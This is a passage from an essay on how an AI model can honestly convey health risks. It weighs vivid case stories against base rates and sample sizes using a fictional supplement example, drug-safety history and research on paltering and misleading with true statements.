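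The evidence is weaker for the pictograph alone than for the combination. The summary of the second study gives a p-value below 0.001, but the reported chi-squared of 6.44 corresponds to about 0.01 in a comparison of two groups. The pictograph might also have made bypass more attractive without reducing the anecdotes' influence, just as a similar picture raised ratings of vitamin B-12 injections without reducing the influence of Jamie's story.

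Pictographs are poorly suited to rare harms. If 4 in 100,000 users of a sleep aid have a liver injury, a picture of 1,000 users will usually have nobody coloured in. An assistant could still use a pictograph to show how many users slept better.

A story of harm rarely mentions what the treatment does for other people. A *fact box* provides this information in a short table that shows the benefits and harms for equal numbers of people with and without the treatment. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested fact boxes for drugs against the summaries that usually accompanied drug advertisements. When choosing between two heartburn drugs, 68% of people with fact boxes picked the better one, compared with 31% of the others. In the supplement case, a fact box would put the number of people who sleep better beside the number with liver injuries. It would not include the story,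 so the assistant would have to explain separately how the two relate.

### Saying how good the evidence is

A precise rate can come from poor evidence. Many health organisations use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are of a finding, and it has standard wording for each level:

- High certainty: "The supplement improves sleep."
- Moderate certainty: "The supplement probably improves sleep."
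- Low certainty: "The supplement may improve sleep."
- Very low certainty: "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of the supplement on sleep."

Matching each hedge to a certainty rating makes hedges consistent, so that "may" depends on the evidence and not on the writer's mood. But readers who don't know the scale can't tell that "probably" and "may" refer to different ratings, and they may take a high-certainty sentence about a supplement to mean that it helps everyone. An assistant using this wording should add the reason for the rating, such as "because the only trial had 40 people".

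Telling readers that a figure is uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in it and its source, according to five experiments with 5,780 people that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. The researchers gave readers figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty, and ran one of the experiments on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly when it was stated in words. Giving a numerical range had little effect on trust. An assistant should therefore prefer "between 1 and 4 in 100,000" to "there is some uncertainty about this figure", which is also less informative.

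The effects of showing uncertainty in health figures need more research. Ancker and colleagues judged the evidence on whether showing uncertainty affects trust insufficient, and findings on whether it makes a risk seem larger were inconsistent.

Ranges cover chance errors, but a study can have worse problems. In two trials with 2,140 Americans, published in 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed people a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. People told that the evidence was low quality trusted the information about 0.25 standard deviations less than people told nothing about its quality, and they thought eye protection was less effective. People told that the evidence was high quality responded no differently from those told nothing.

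Readers therefore seem to assume evidence is good unless told otherwise. If so, an assistant that doesn't mention a study's low quality, in order to protect the user's trust, will lead them to give the study too much weight. Users should trust a finding somewhat less when the evidence for it is weak. It would be more worrying if users also stopped trusting the assistant when it had good evidence, but these trials did not test that.

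### Detail and tone in assistants' answers

Most of the experiments above used leaflets, graphics or short texts. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested responses from an AI. They asked 304 people to rate factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. Brief responses had one source and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or assertive ("undoubtedly").

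Detailed responses moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than brief ones. A neutral tone moved them most, by 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for an assertive tone and 10.6 for a hedged one. The assertive tone was no better than the hedged one at getting people to change sides.

Larger changes in people's beliefs were often improvements here, because the AI was always right about the factual claims. People's accuracy on these claims rose from 63% to 80%. The hedged answers had the same content as the neutral ones but changed people's beliefs less, which suggests that unnecessary hedging can lead people to change their beliefs too little.

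In almost 10% of cases, participants misidentified which side the AI had taken, and most of those who did so then moved away from its actual position. An assistant should therefore answer the user's question directly before giving the evidence for each side.

### Long explanations and general warnings

Longer answers can make people more confident without helping them judge what is true. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the probability that models had answered test questions correctly. One experiment varied how sure the answers sounded and how long they were. People were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers that came with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

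The long explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would have rated the right one higher 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare answers, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the models' default explanations did not convey.

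Steyvers and colleagues then selected the ratings in which the wording had matched the model's probability, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model gave a low probability of being right. In this selection, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models are now old, and the experiment concerned whether an answer was correct, not how strong a body of evidence was. But it suggests that matching the wording to the model's probability works better than hedging everything or explaining more.

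Explanations can have a similar effect on decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive prose. These "narrative" explanations were ordinary reasoning in sentences, not stories about other people.

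Participants followed the predictions significantly more often when a neutral explanation accompanied them, but their decisions were no more accurate. A further analysis suggested that this was because much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The explanations seem to have made every prediction more convincing, whether or not it was correct.

General warnings about AI can lower people's trust in it without making them more confident about deciding when to use it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, found this in a study of 500 people who read health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read cards explaining the risks of language models, with examples of bad answers. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale,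 and health-specific cards lowered it more than general ones.

Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people's decisions improved, and confidence alone does not show that they did. Lower trust may also be appropriate for people who had trusted AI too much. Still, a general warning about AI gives users as much reason to doubt a figure from 400,000 people as a guess. In the supplement case, the user needs to know which figures are weak and why.

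### Two replies to the supplement case

The replies below apply these findings to the user who has read about one person's liver failure and asks whether the supplement is dangerous. All the facts and figures are fictional, and nobody has tested the replies on readers.

Suppose the assistant has found health records for 400,000 people who took the supplement for a year, of whom 16 had a serious liver injury. In a similar group of 400,000 people who did not take it, 8 did. The assistant has also found a trial of 40 people with no liver problems, and a second published story. A poor reply might use this material as follows:

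| Poor reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "That sounds terrifying, and you're right to be worried." | The reply endorses the user's fear before giving any evidence. |
| "Liver failure is a rare but serious side effect of this supplement." | "Rare" could mean almost any rate, and may alarm the user more than the number would. |
| "Another user, a mother of two, needed a transplant after only six weeks." | The assistant found this case by searching for liver failure. It adds little evidence but will probably make the risk seem larger. |
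| "Research has found twice as many liver injuries among people who take it." | This is true, but it hides how low both rates are. With 16 injuries against 8, the difference could also be due to chance. |
| "On the other hand, a clinical trial found no liver problems." | The trial had only 40 people. Even if the supplement injured 1 user in 1,000, such a trial would find no injuries 96% of the time. |
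| "AI can make mistakes, so please consult a doctor." | The warning applies equally to every sentence and doesn't tell the user what is uncertain. |

A user could finish this reply with two frightening stories, a doubled risk and no idea how many people the supplement harms. A better reply gives the rate first and then explains how the story fits into it:

| Better reply | Comment |
|---|---|
| "For most people, the risk looks very small. In one year, about 4 in 100,000 people who took it had a serious liver injury, compared with about 2 in 100,000 similar people who didn't." | The reply answers the question at once. It gives both absolute rates with the same denominator, and states the group and the period. |
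| "These rates come from the records of 800,000 people, half of whom took it. There were only 24 injuries in total, so the extra risk could be anywhere from zero to about 4 in 100,000." | The user learns how much evidence there is, and a numerical range shows the uncertainty without a vague hedge. |
| "The person whose story you read is one of the 16 injured users in those records, so the rates already include that case." | The story now has a place among a stated number of cases. The user has no reason to add it to the figures as further evidence. |
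| "You heard about this person because a magazine was looking for a case of liver failure. It had no reason to write about the other 399,984 users." | This explains the selection process and gives the denominator that the story left out. The assistant doesn't repeat the distressing details. |
| "The records probably miss some injuries. If they missed nine in ten, the extra risk would be about 20 in 100,000." | The user can see how much this weakness could matter. Even the higher figure is far below the extra 100 in 100,000 that H would imply. |
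| "I found no good figures for people who already have liver disease or who take medicines that can harm the liver. If either applies to you, ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking more." | The reply identifies a specific gap and the people it affects, so the advice to consult someone has a reason behind it. |
| "If your skin or eyes turn yellow or your urine turns dark, stop taking it and get medical help straight away. If it only helps you a little, you could reasonably decide to stop anyway." | A low rate is no help to someone who is already ill. The reply also leaves room for a user who understands the risk and still doesn't think the benefit is worth it. |

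The better reply is more than twice as long as the poor one, which might make the user more confident in it for no good reason, and it has more figures than they are likely to remember the next day. If the user wants a short answer, the assistant could give just the comparison and show where the story fits in it: "About 4 in 100,000 people who take it have a serious liver injury in a year, compared with 2 in 100,000 who don't take it. The first figure comes from 16 cases among 400,000 users, and the person you read about is one of the 16."

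## When a single case should change a mind, and which base rate applies

The better reply could place the story among 16 known injuries only because somebody had kept records of 800,000 people. Nobody has such records for a new product, and the first sign that it harms people may be one patient's story. An assistant that always preferred statistics to stories would miss that sign.

That rule also fails when the claim is universal. Suppose a manufacturer says its supplement never injures the liver. A single liver injury caused by the supplement refutes this, however many people have taken it safely. If doctors have weighed all the evidence and are 90% sure that the supplement injured one patient's liver, the manufacturer's claim is at most 10% likely to be true.

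The same injury may hardly affect belief that the supplement injures 1 user in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, because some users will be injured at either rate. A user who asks whether the supplement is dangerous may want to know whether it can injure the liver or how often it does. One good case can answer the first question but seldom the second.

### Thalidomide

On 16 December 1961, *The Lancet* published a letter about thalidomide by William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who had prescribed the drug for morning sickness. According to the James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, he reported that one in five women who had taken it in early pregnancy had given birth to a severely malformed child. According to EDSITEment, he came to suspect the drug after three babies with extremely rare abnormalities were born at his hospital within weeks, all to his own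 patients.

McBride had a denominator, which most stories lack, because he had prescribed the drug himself and knew roughly how many of his patients had taken it. The abnormality was also almost unheard of in other births.

Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose a malformation normally affects 1 birth in 10,000, and an obstetrician sees it in two of ten babies whose mothers took a new drug. If the drug is harmless, the chance of at least two such births in ten is about 1 in 2 million. To allow for selection, suppose also that 10,000 obstetricians each have ten such patients, and that any of them would write to a journal after seeing two cases. If the drug is harmless, the chance that at least one would write is still only about 0.45%. If the drug harms one baby in five, such a letter is practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 220, enough to raise a belief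 that the drug is harmful from 5% to 92%. The ratio was about 1 for a search through a million supplement users for one liver injury.

Sydney University Press reports that Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide, and that he presented this a month before McBride's letter appeared. Lenz also compared the rate of the defect among users' babies with the rate doctors would normally expect. West Germany had thousands of affected babies, while East Germany had none. Within months, comparisons like these had confirmed the suspicion raised by the first cases.

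### How often first reports are right

Thalidomide is itself a striking case that people retell because the doctors were right. To find out how often such warnings are right, we need reports that nobody chose for their outcome. Venning (1982), in *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, went through the 1963 issues of four leading medical journals and found 47 anecdotal first reports of a drug reaction. Venning judged 28 convincing from their details. Later evidence had confirmed only 7 of the other 19 after 18 years.

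Venning did not require later confirmation for the 28 convincing warnings, so the figure of 35 out of 47, or 74%, is not the share that proved correct. Some of the 12 unconfirmed warnings may also have been true, since researchers often don't check. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, looked into 56 suspected reactions that researchers had identified by screening databases of reports, and found no studies that had tested them.

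Venning's examples show which details make a report strong. Five patients developed a rare kidney disorder, Fanconi syndrome, after taking degraded tetracycline. Both the disorder and the use of degraded tetracycline were unusual, so coincidence was a poor explanation. Reports that contraceptive pills caused hair loss kept arriving after 1963, but they did not settle the matter, because hair loss is common and many women on the pill would have had it anyway.

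Regulators have often acted on case reports. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that case reports were the best evidence behind 71% of withdrawals of non-herbal medicines. That share fell from 85% for medicines launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008. The review covers only medicines that left the market, so it can't show how often case reports raise false alarms.

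### How reviewers score a single case

To judge whether a drug caused a patient's symptoms or the symptoms merely followed it, drug-safety reviewers ask whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped the drug (*dechallenge*) and whether they came back when the patient took it again (*rechallenge*). *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes an early warning of this kind about thalidomide. In a letter, Leslie Florence reported that patients' hands and feet tingled after months on the drug and that the symptoms subsided when they stopped taking it.

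The US FDA's guidance, *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment*, accepts that even one well-documented case can justify investigating, particularly if the symptoms returned when the patient took the drug again or if they almost never occur without a drug. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization, is a little stricter. Its *Clinical assessment* notes that reviewers typically need more than one report.

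Many reviewers use the Naranjo scale, which has ten questions. A total of 9 or more means the drug "definitely" caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means "probably", 1 to 4 "possibly", and 0 or less "doubtful". The table scores a bare story of liver injury and an invented case with much better documentation:

| Question | Points | Bare story | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | Yes +1 | 0 | 0 |
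| Did the reaction follow the drug? | Yes +2, no −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve after stopping? | Yes +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on rechallenge? | Yes +2, no −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | Yes −1, no +2 | 0 (unknown) | +2 |
| Did a placebo also produce it? | Yes −1, no +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | Yes +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the severity follow the dose? | Yes +1 | 0 | 0 |
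| Had the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | Yes +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective tests confirm it? | Yes +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | | **3, possible** | **8, probable** |

Reviewers add these points much as Good added decibans, but the points do not measure likelihood ratios. Every published story of a supplement injury describes an injury that followed the supplement, so the timing does little to separate injuries the supplement caused from coincidences. Timing still earns 2 points, as many as an injury that returns when the patient takes the supplement again. In *Herpetic anterior uveitis following COVID-19 vaccines*, all nine patients with an eye inflammation scored 2, or "possible". They gained 2 points for timing and 1 for objective tests, and lost 1 because other causes could explain the inflammation.

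RUCAM is a more specialised scale for liver injuries. *Acute liver injury linked to an adulterated weight-loss product* reports a score of 9, the lowest that counts as "highly probable", for a patient who fell ill five days after starting the product. Most of the points came from the timing, a rapid recovery after stopping the product, and tests that excluded other diseases. The patient also got one point for taking no other drugs that harm the liver. The points table in *A case report and a literature review of drug-induced liver injury* gives no point for this, which would lower the total to 8 and the verdict to "probable".

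An assistant should report the reasons behind a verdict along with the verdict. *Challenges and Future of Drug-Induced Liver Injury Research* notes that RUCAM scores are subjective, differ between reviewers, and are especially hard to apply to supplements. Reviewers also often lack the most useful information. In *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients*, a study in Ethiopia, nobody knew in about 80% of cases whether the reaction had returned when the drug was given again.

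Some cases need no scoring. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, list four kinds of reaction that can establish the cause in one patient:

- The injured tissue contains the drug itself, as when a kidney stone consists almost entirely of it.
- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when aspirin held in the mouth causes an ulcer there.
- A physical test reproduces the reaction, such as a skin test with the drug and ultraviolet light.
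- The patient has an infection from the same organism that contaminated the product.

Even then, Aronson and Hauben write, researchers need other data to estimate the size of the risk. The same holds for turmeric. *Rarely reported cases of hepatotoxicity associated with turmeric- and curcuminoid-containing dietary supplements* describes several liver injuries that returned when patients took the product again. These cases are good evidence that turmeric products can injure the liver, but researchers can't calculate a rate from any number of them without knowing how many people took the products.

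### Which group a person belongs to

Even when a rate exists, it may be the wrong one for the person asking. Suppose 1% of all people who take a medicine have a serious side effect, but 20% of those with a certain kidney condition do. If a user with that condition asks about the risk, the answer is 20%, even though the 1% figure is accurate and based on more people.

If 2% of users have the condition, they account for 0.4 percentage points of the overall 1% risk, and the risk for everyone else is about 0.6%, so the 1% average fits neither group. We can also reach 20% by treating the condition as evidence. It is present in 40% of people with the side effect and about 1.6% of those without it, a likelihood ratio of about 25. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 99 by 25 gives about 1 to 4, or 20%. An assistant that starts from 20% and then raises it because of the condition counts the condition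 twice.

Everyone belongs to many groups at once, such as people over 50, people with the condition and people on a low dose, and each group may have a different rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between them the *reference class problem*. In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that it affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency, and that probabilities are always relative to some condition. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that this problem, not the choice of interpretation, is the real obstacle to giving one person a probability. An assistant should therefore say "20% for people with this condition" and avoid presenting the figure as the user's own fixed risk.

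The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics, but narrower groups have fewer people, which makes their statistics less reliable. If the 20% came from 1 person in 5, a uniform prior would put the true rate anywhere between about 4% and 64%. If it came from 200 people in 1,000, the range would be about 18% to 23%. With only five people, the assistant should move the estimate part of the way towards the general rate, unless there is a good biological reason to expect a large difference.

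Sometimes nobody has studied the group the user belongs to. Suppose the user with the condition also takes a low dose, and the risk for everyone on a low dose is 0.5%. If the dose changes the odds by the same factor whether or not someone has the condition, the user's risk is about 11%. But if the condition makes any dose equally dangerous, the risk is still 20%. The assistant should give both figures and explain the assumption behind each.

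A narrower group can have a much higher risk than other people and still have a low absolute risk. *Common Causes of Drug-Induced Liver Injury in 2025* reports that 72% of patients with liver injuries from green tea extract carried a gene variant called HLA-B\*35:01, compared with 11% of the general population. At those rates, carriers would have about 21 times the risk of non-carriers. But if we assume that the extract injures 1 user in 100,000 overall, the risk for carriers would still be only about 6.5 in 100,000. *Fasting, Systemic Epigallocatechin-3-Gallate Exposure, and Hepatotoxicity* advises against routine screening for the variant, mainly because the variant is common and the injury is rare, so nearly everyone who tested positive would be fine.

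### Base rates that do not fit the case

Koehler criticized the research on base-rate neglect more broadly, arguing that few tasks fit the simple Bayesian framework without some doubt about how to apply it. Textbook problems supply one correct base rate, but real base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or unstable.

In the cab problem, the base rate was the 15% of the city's cabs that are green, but the accident happened at night. If green cabs did half of the city's cab driving at night, the prior odds would be even and the correct answer would be 80%, the answer people usually give in error. The problem doesn't suggest that green cabs drive more at night, so this doesn't justify answering 80%. But someone investigating a real accident ought to check what share of the night driving green cabs do.

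A base rate for liver injuries can mislead in similar ways. It may come from a recipe the manufacturer has since changed, or from people who took half the dose. In the weight-loss case above, the suspected causes were drugs that should not have been in the product. A rate for the plant on the label would not have reflected that risk, and the case was little evidence against the plant.

An imperfect base rate can still be useful, since a rate from a slightly different group is usually a better starting point than no rate. *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, distinguishes between a base rate that permits a probability judgment and one that requires it, and allows for probabilities that have no single definite value. An assistant can apply these ideas by giving a range of starting points and checking whether its advice would be the same across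 that range.

### When no base rate exists, or two conflict

If nobody has measured the risk, the assistant should say so. It can then offer a rate for similar products as a rough guide and explain why this product might differ.

Case reports can sometimes set limits on a risk, and *Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* describes a method. Suppose a regulator has 600 reports of problems with the supplement, 12 of them liver injuries, and 2 million people have taken it. Dividing 12 by 2 million gives a lower limit of 0.6 in 100,000, if the reports are genuine and not duplicates. Dividing 12 by 600 gives an upper limit of 2 in 100. The upper limit assumes that users have at most one bad episode each on average, and that people report liver injuries more readily than other problems.

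Both rates in the supplement case fall between those limits, so the limits can't settle whether H is true. The lower limit also doesn't hold if something else caused the injuries. Still, the user would learn that a risk of 1 in 10 is implausible and that nobody can yet promise a risk below 1 in a million.

When two rates conflict, the assistant should first check whether they measure the same thing. One study might find liver injuries in 1 user in 200 and another in 1 in 50,000, because the first counted any abnormal blood test and the second counted hospital admissions. Both could be right, and their average, about 1 in 400, would not be the rate of either outcome. If the studies did count the same thing, the assistant should give more weight to the one whose participants and doses are closer to the user's, and report the other as well.

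### When the user's own experience is the evidence

Users also bring evidence about themselves, such as getting a headache whenever they take the supplement. They are asking about their own bodies, so the share of all people taking it who get headaches is only a starting point.

Suppose this user gets headaches on 10% of days anyway, but would get one on 80% of the days they took the supplement if it were the cause. Each headache on a day they restart it then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If they restart it three times and get a headache each time, the combined ratio is 512, which would raise the probability that the supplement is the cause from 5% to 96%. That is more evidence about this user's own headaches than any large trial could provide.

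But expecting a headache can help cause one. If expectation raised the 10% to 40%, each restart would have a ratio of only 2, and the belief would rise to about 30%. Aronson and Hauben note that rechallenge is stronger evidence when the patient doesn't know they are taking the drug, or when doctors compare the drug with a placebo. The user should also count the days when they took the supplement and felt fine, which are easier to forget.

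This kind of test is suitable only for mild symptoms that pass quickly. An assistant should never suggest restarting a supplement that may have injured someone's liver, because the second injury could be worse. It should send the user to a doctor, and can add that regulators collect reports of suspected reactions. Patients and their families are sometimes the first to notice a harm. According to the James Lind Library, the mother of a young woman with a rare vaginal tumour suggested a link with diethylstilboestrol, which the mother had taken while pregnant two decades earlier.

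### Stories about what an experience is like

Victoria Shaffer and Brian Zikmund-Fisher, who study medical decisions, distinguish stories about outcomes, such as "She took it and her liver failed," from stories about what an experience is like, such as an account of months of exhaustion while waiting for a transplant. Readers can learn from the second kind what liver failure would mean for them, which they can't learn from an injury rate, but the story doesn't change how common liver failure is.

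An experience story can reasonably change a decision even when the estimated risk stays the same. Suppose the supplement adds 2 liver injuries per 100,000 users, and a user considers such an injury 20,000 times as bad as a year of slightly better sleep is good. The expected harm is 0.4 times the benefit, so taking the supplement makes sense. If the account of the transplant convinces the user that the injury would be 100,000 times as bad, the expected harm is twice the benefit, and stopping makes sense. The user has not over-updated, because their estimate of how often the injury occurs is the same as before.

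Selection affects these stories too, because people with the worst recoveries may be the most likely to write about them. The assistant should therefore say how typical the experience is among people with the injury. Many stories, like the user's, describe both an outcome and what it was like. The assistant can use the user's story to explain how serious liver failure is and take its frequency from the records.

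### Questions to ask about a case

A case may deserve a large change in belief if it does well on these questions, whether or not the story is gripping:

1. Is the claim that something never happens, or is it about how often it happens? One sound case can refute the first kind of claim.
2. How many people could have produced this story, and how did it come to light?
3. How often does the same thing happen to people who didn't take the product?
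4. Did the symptoms stop and return with the product, or did tests find a physical trace of it in the injury?
5. Do the available statistics already include this case?
6. Does the user share a condition, dose or batch with the patient that would put them in a group with a different risk?

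## Whether an assistant answers for its words or for the belief they produce

An assistant may work out that a case shows little about how often a supplement injures people, and still mention only the case. Suppose it tells the user in the supplement case: "Yes, at least one person's liver failed after taking it." That is true. But the user will probably conclude that liver failure is a real prospect for anyone who takes the supplement, even if the assistant has records showing about 4 serious injuries a year per 100,000 users. If honesty requires only true sentences, the reply is honest. The following argument concludes that true sentences are not enough:

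1. An assistant can foresee that some accurate answers will leave a false impression.
2. A speaker is answerable for a false impression that it foresees and could cheaply prevent by adding something true and relevant.
3. A base rate or a sample size is often such an addition.
4. So in those cases, an honest assistant should supply the base rate or the sample size.

A speaker is "answerable" for a false impression if we can fairly count that impression as a fault in the answer. This can apply to an AI even if the AI can't deserve blame, because the developer who trained and released it can.

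A "false impression" has to include beliefs that go further than the evidence, because often nobody knows the true rate. If a magazine story raises a user's confidence in the higher injury rate, 1 in 1,000, from 5% to 50%, that confidence goes further than the evidence and counts as a false impression, even if the rate later turns out to be correct.

### What an assistant can foresee and prevent

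An assistant usually can't predict how far a particular user will overestimate a risk, but it doesn't need to, just as a shopkeeper who leaves a floor wet doesn't need to know which customer will slip. Developers can estimate how many users will make the mistake, because their models answer the same kind of question many times. If 10,000 people ask about the supplement and a quarter of them tend to overestimate rare risks after reading a story, the developer can expect about 2,500 mistakes.

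A base rate is less certain to prevent the mistake. Jamie's story lowered ratings of the headache treatment even among people who had the full trial result, and people soon forget most statistics. The argument still holds if the base rate removes only part of the error, but an assistant that adds a figure in a form nobody will absorb has done little to meet its responsibility.

### Misleading people with true statements

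The second premise needs the most support, because many people think that misleading someone with true statements is less bad than lying. In 2012 the philosopher Jennifer Saul tested this idea with an invented case. George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, so he cooks her dinner in peanut oil. When she asks whether he put any peanuts in it, he truthfully says no. It would be absurd to give George credit for avoiding a lie. Saul concluded that misleading people is not, in general, morally better than lying to them.

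Psychologists call this kind of deception *paltering*. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines it as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". A car seller palters if a buyer asks whether the engine has ever failed and the seller replies that it started first time on a freezing morning last week. The paper distinguishes paltering from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which passively leaves out relevant information.

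The researchers ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, with more than 1,750 participants, according to Time. The Los Angeles Times (2016) reports that 52% of the experienced negotiators they surveyed on a Harvard Business School course admitted to paltering. Participants thought paltering was more ethical than lying or leaving out relevant information.

Rogers and colleagues found that people who palter, or mislead by saying true things, stress that they told the truth, while their targets stress that they were misled. Targets judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question, as most of what an assistant writes does.

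These findings can't settle whether paltering is wrong, but they suggest that speakers judge their own misleading statements too leniently. A developer that checks only whether each sentence of an answer is true is using the palterer's standard. The exact figures deserve some caution because Harvard concluded that one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which Gino denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* lists the source of the data for each paltering study.

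The supplement case also differs from paltering. George wants Frieda to believe something false, and most negotiators who palter want to mislead too, but an assistant that mentions a liver failure may not. In the Harvard Gazette (2014), Todd Rogers described a palterer as someone who "knowingly leads the listener to a false conclusion", which requires knowledge but perhaps not a wish to deceive. The second premise goes further, because it covers any false impression the speaker foresees, including one the speaker would prefer to avoid.

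Medical law offers a closer precedent. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a pregnant woman with diabetes. Her obstetrician had not told her about a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth, partly out of concern that women who knew of it would choose a caesarean. The complication occurred and left the baby with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. The ruling doesn't prove the premise for assistants, because doctors owe their patients more than a chatbot owes a stranger, but it is an example of a duty to inform that doesn't depend on an intention to deceive.

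### Objections to the argument

One objection is that adults are responsible for their own inferences, so if the assistant's sentences are true and the user draws a bad conclusion from them, the mistake is the user's. But holding the assistant responsible doesn't make the user any less responsible. A user can be at fault for reading carelessly while the assistant is at fault for leaving out a figure it had. Even a careful reader can't work out from a story how many people took the supplement without harm. The objection does hold for inferences that nobody would expect. If the user learns that the risk is 4 in 100,000 and decides that the supplement must be safe for their dog, the assistant isn't at fault.

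Added context can also make answers long and patronising, so the premise covers only false impressions that the speaker could easily prevent. Suppose a sentence takes six seconds to read and stops 1 reader in 50 from giving up a supplement that helps them. Readers then spend a total of five minutes on it for each mistake it prevents. For a caveat of the same length that helps only 1 reader in 10,000, the total is nearly 17 hours, and the caveat may distract people from the sentence that matters. The judges in *Montgomery* made a similar point when they warned that bombarding patients with technical information does not fulfil a doctor's duty. A figure such as "about 4 in 100,000 people a year" is also less likely to patronise the user than a warning that "vivid stories can cloud our judgment".

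A harder objection to answer is that someone must choose the prior. We can call a user's belief wrong only if we know what the right belief would be, and that depends on what the user already believed. An assistant that pushed every user towards the same number would be imposing its own prior. It can avoid this by explaining how little the story adds, giving the injury rate, and leaving users to combine these with whatever else they know.

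The assistant still has to choose which rate to give. In the supplement case, the choice between all users and users with liver disease is fairly easy to explain. On a contested political question, such as whether a group commits a lot of crime, the choice of comparison group can decide the conclusion, and an assistant could use that choice to steer people without saying anything false. In both cases, it should name the group behind each rate and report more than one rate where the choice matters. If it left out the rate, the user would guess it from the story, so the answer still wouldn't be neutral.

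Finally, a user may want only the story. Someone recovering from liver failure may want to read about other people's recoveries, and a novelist may need one believable patient. Neither is trying to find out how common the injury is, so the assistant has no particular reason to expect a false impression, and the argument doesn't apply. If a user is deciding whether to stop a medicine but asks for stories without statistics, the assistant could mention once that it has a figure and then do as the user asks.

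### The reader who triples every risk

Suppose an assistant knows that the true risk of some side effect is 3% and that the reader triples every risk they hear. If it says "3%", the reader will believe 9%, but if it says "1%", the reader will believe the correct 3%.

The argument above requires only true additions, so it doesn't imply that an assistant should say "1%", though this might seem to follow if the assistant is answerable for the beliefs it produces. We still need a reason for restricting the additions to true ones.

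Uncertainty about how the reader will interpret a risk is not enough of a reason to state the true figure. Suppose the true risk is 3%, and the assistant doesn't know whether the reader will triple the figure it gives or take it at face value. Saying "3%" causes an error of 6 percentage points if the reader triples it and none otherwise. Saying "1%" causes an error of 2 points if the reader takes it at face value and none otherwise. On average, the false figure produces the smaller error whenever the chance of tripling is above 25%.

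A better reason is that people use a figure for more than forming one belief. Suppose the reader is choosing between this treatment and another whose risk is correctly given in a leaflet as 2%, which they will take to mean 6%. If the assistant says "1%", they will correctly believe that its treatment has a risk of 3%, but will choose it even though it is the riskier one. If the assistant says "3%", they will compare 9% with 6% and choose the safer treatment. The reader might also repeat the "1%" to a friend who takes figures at face value.

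The false statement also stops working if the reader learns that the assistant divides risks by three. The reader will multiply "1%" back to 3%, then triple that out of habit and believe 9% again, so the assistant would have to say "0.33%" to compensate. Other users cannot tell whether "3%" from this assistant means 3%, or a true risk of 9% that the assistant has reduced because it thinks they exaggerate.

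These reasons support treating accurate belief as the goal and truthful wording as a limit on how an assistant may pursue it. Let p be the belief that the evidence supports and B(a) the belief that the reader will have after answer a. An assistant with only the goal would choose the answer as follows:

**choose a to make |B(a) − p| as small as possible**

With the limit, the assistant makes the same choice but considers only true answers. Penalizing false statements would not have the same effect. Suppose the penalty for a false statement equals that for an error of 10 percentage points in the reader's belief. If a reader triples every risk they are told, the truth leaves them with an error of twice the true risk, so the assistant would lie about any risk above 5%. A larger penalty would raise that threshold, but the assistant would still lie whenever the truth caused an error larger than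 the penalty.

Truthful wording isn't enough, though. An assistant could lower the frightened reader's estimate from 9% by describing several satisfied users and hiding a recent warning from a regulator. Every sentence would be true and the final belief might be accurate, but the assistant would still have deceived the reader about the evidence. Another useful test is whether the method would still work if the reader knew about it. An explanation that uses counts of people would pass, but hiding the warning would fail.

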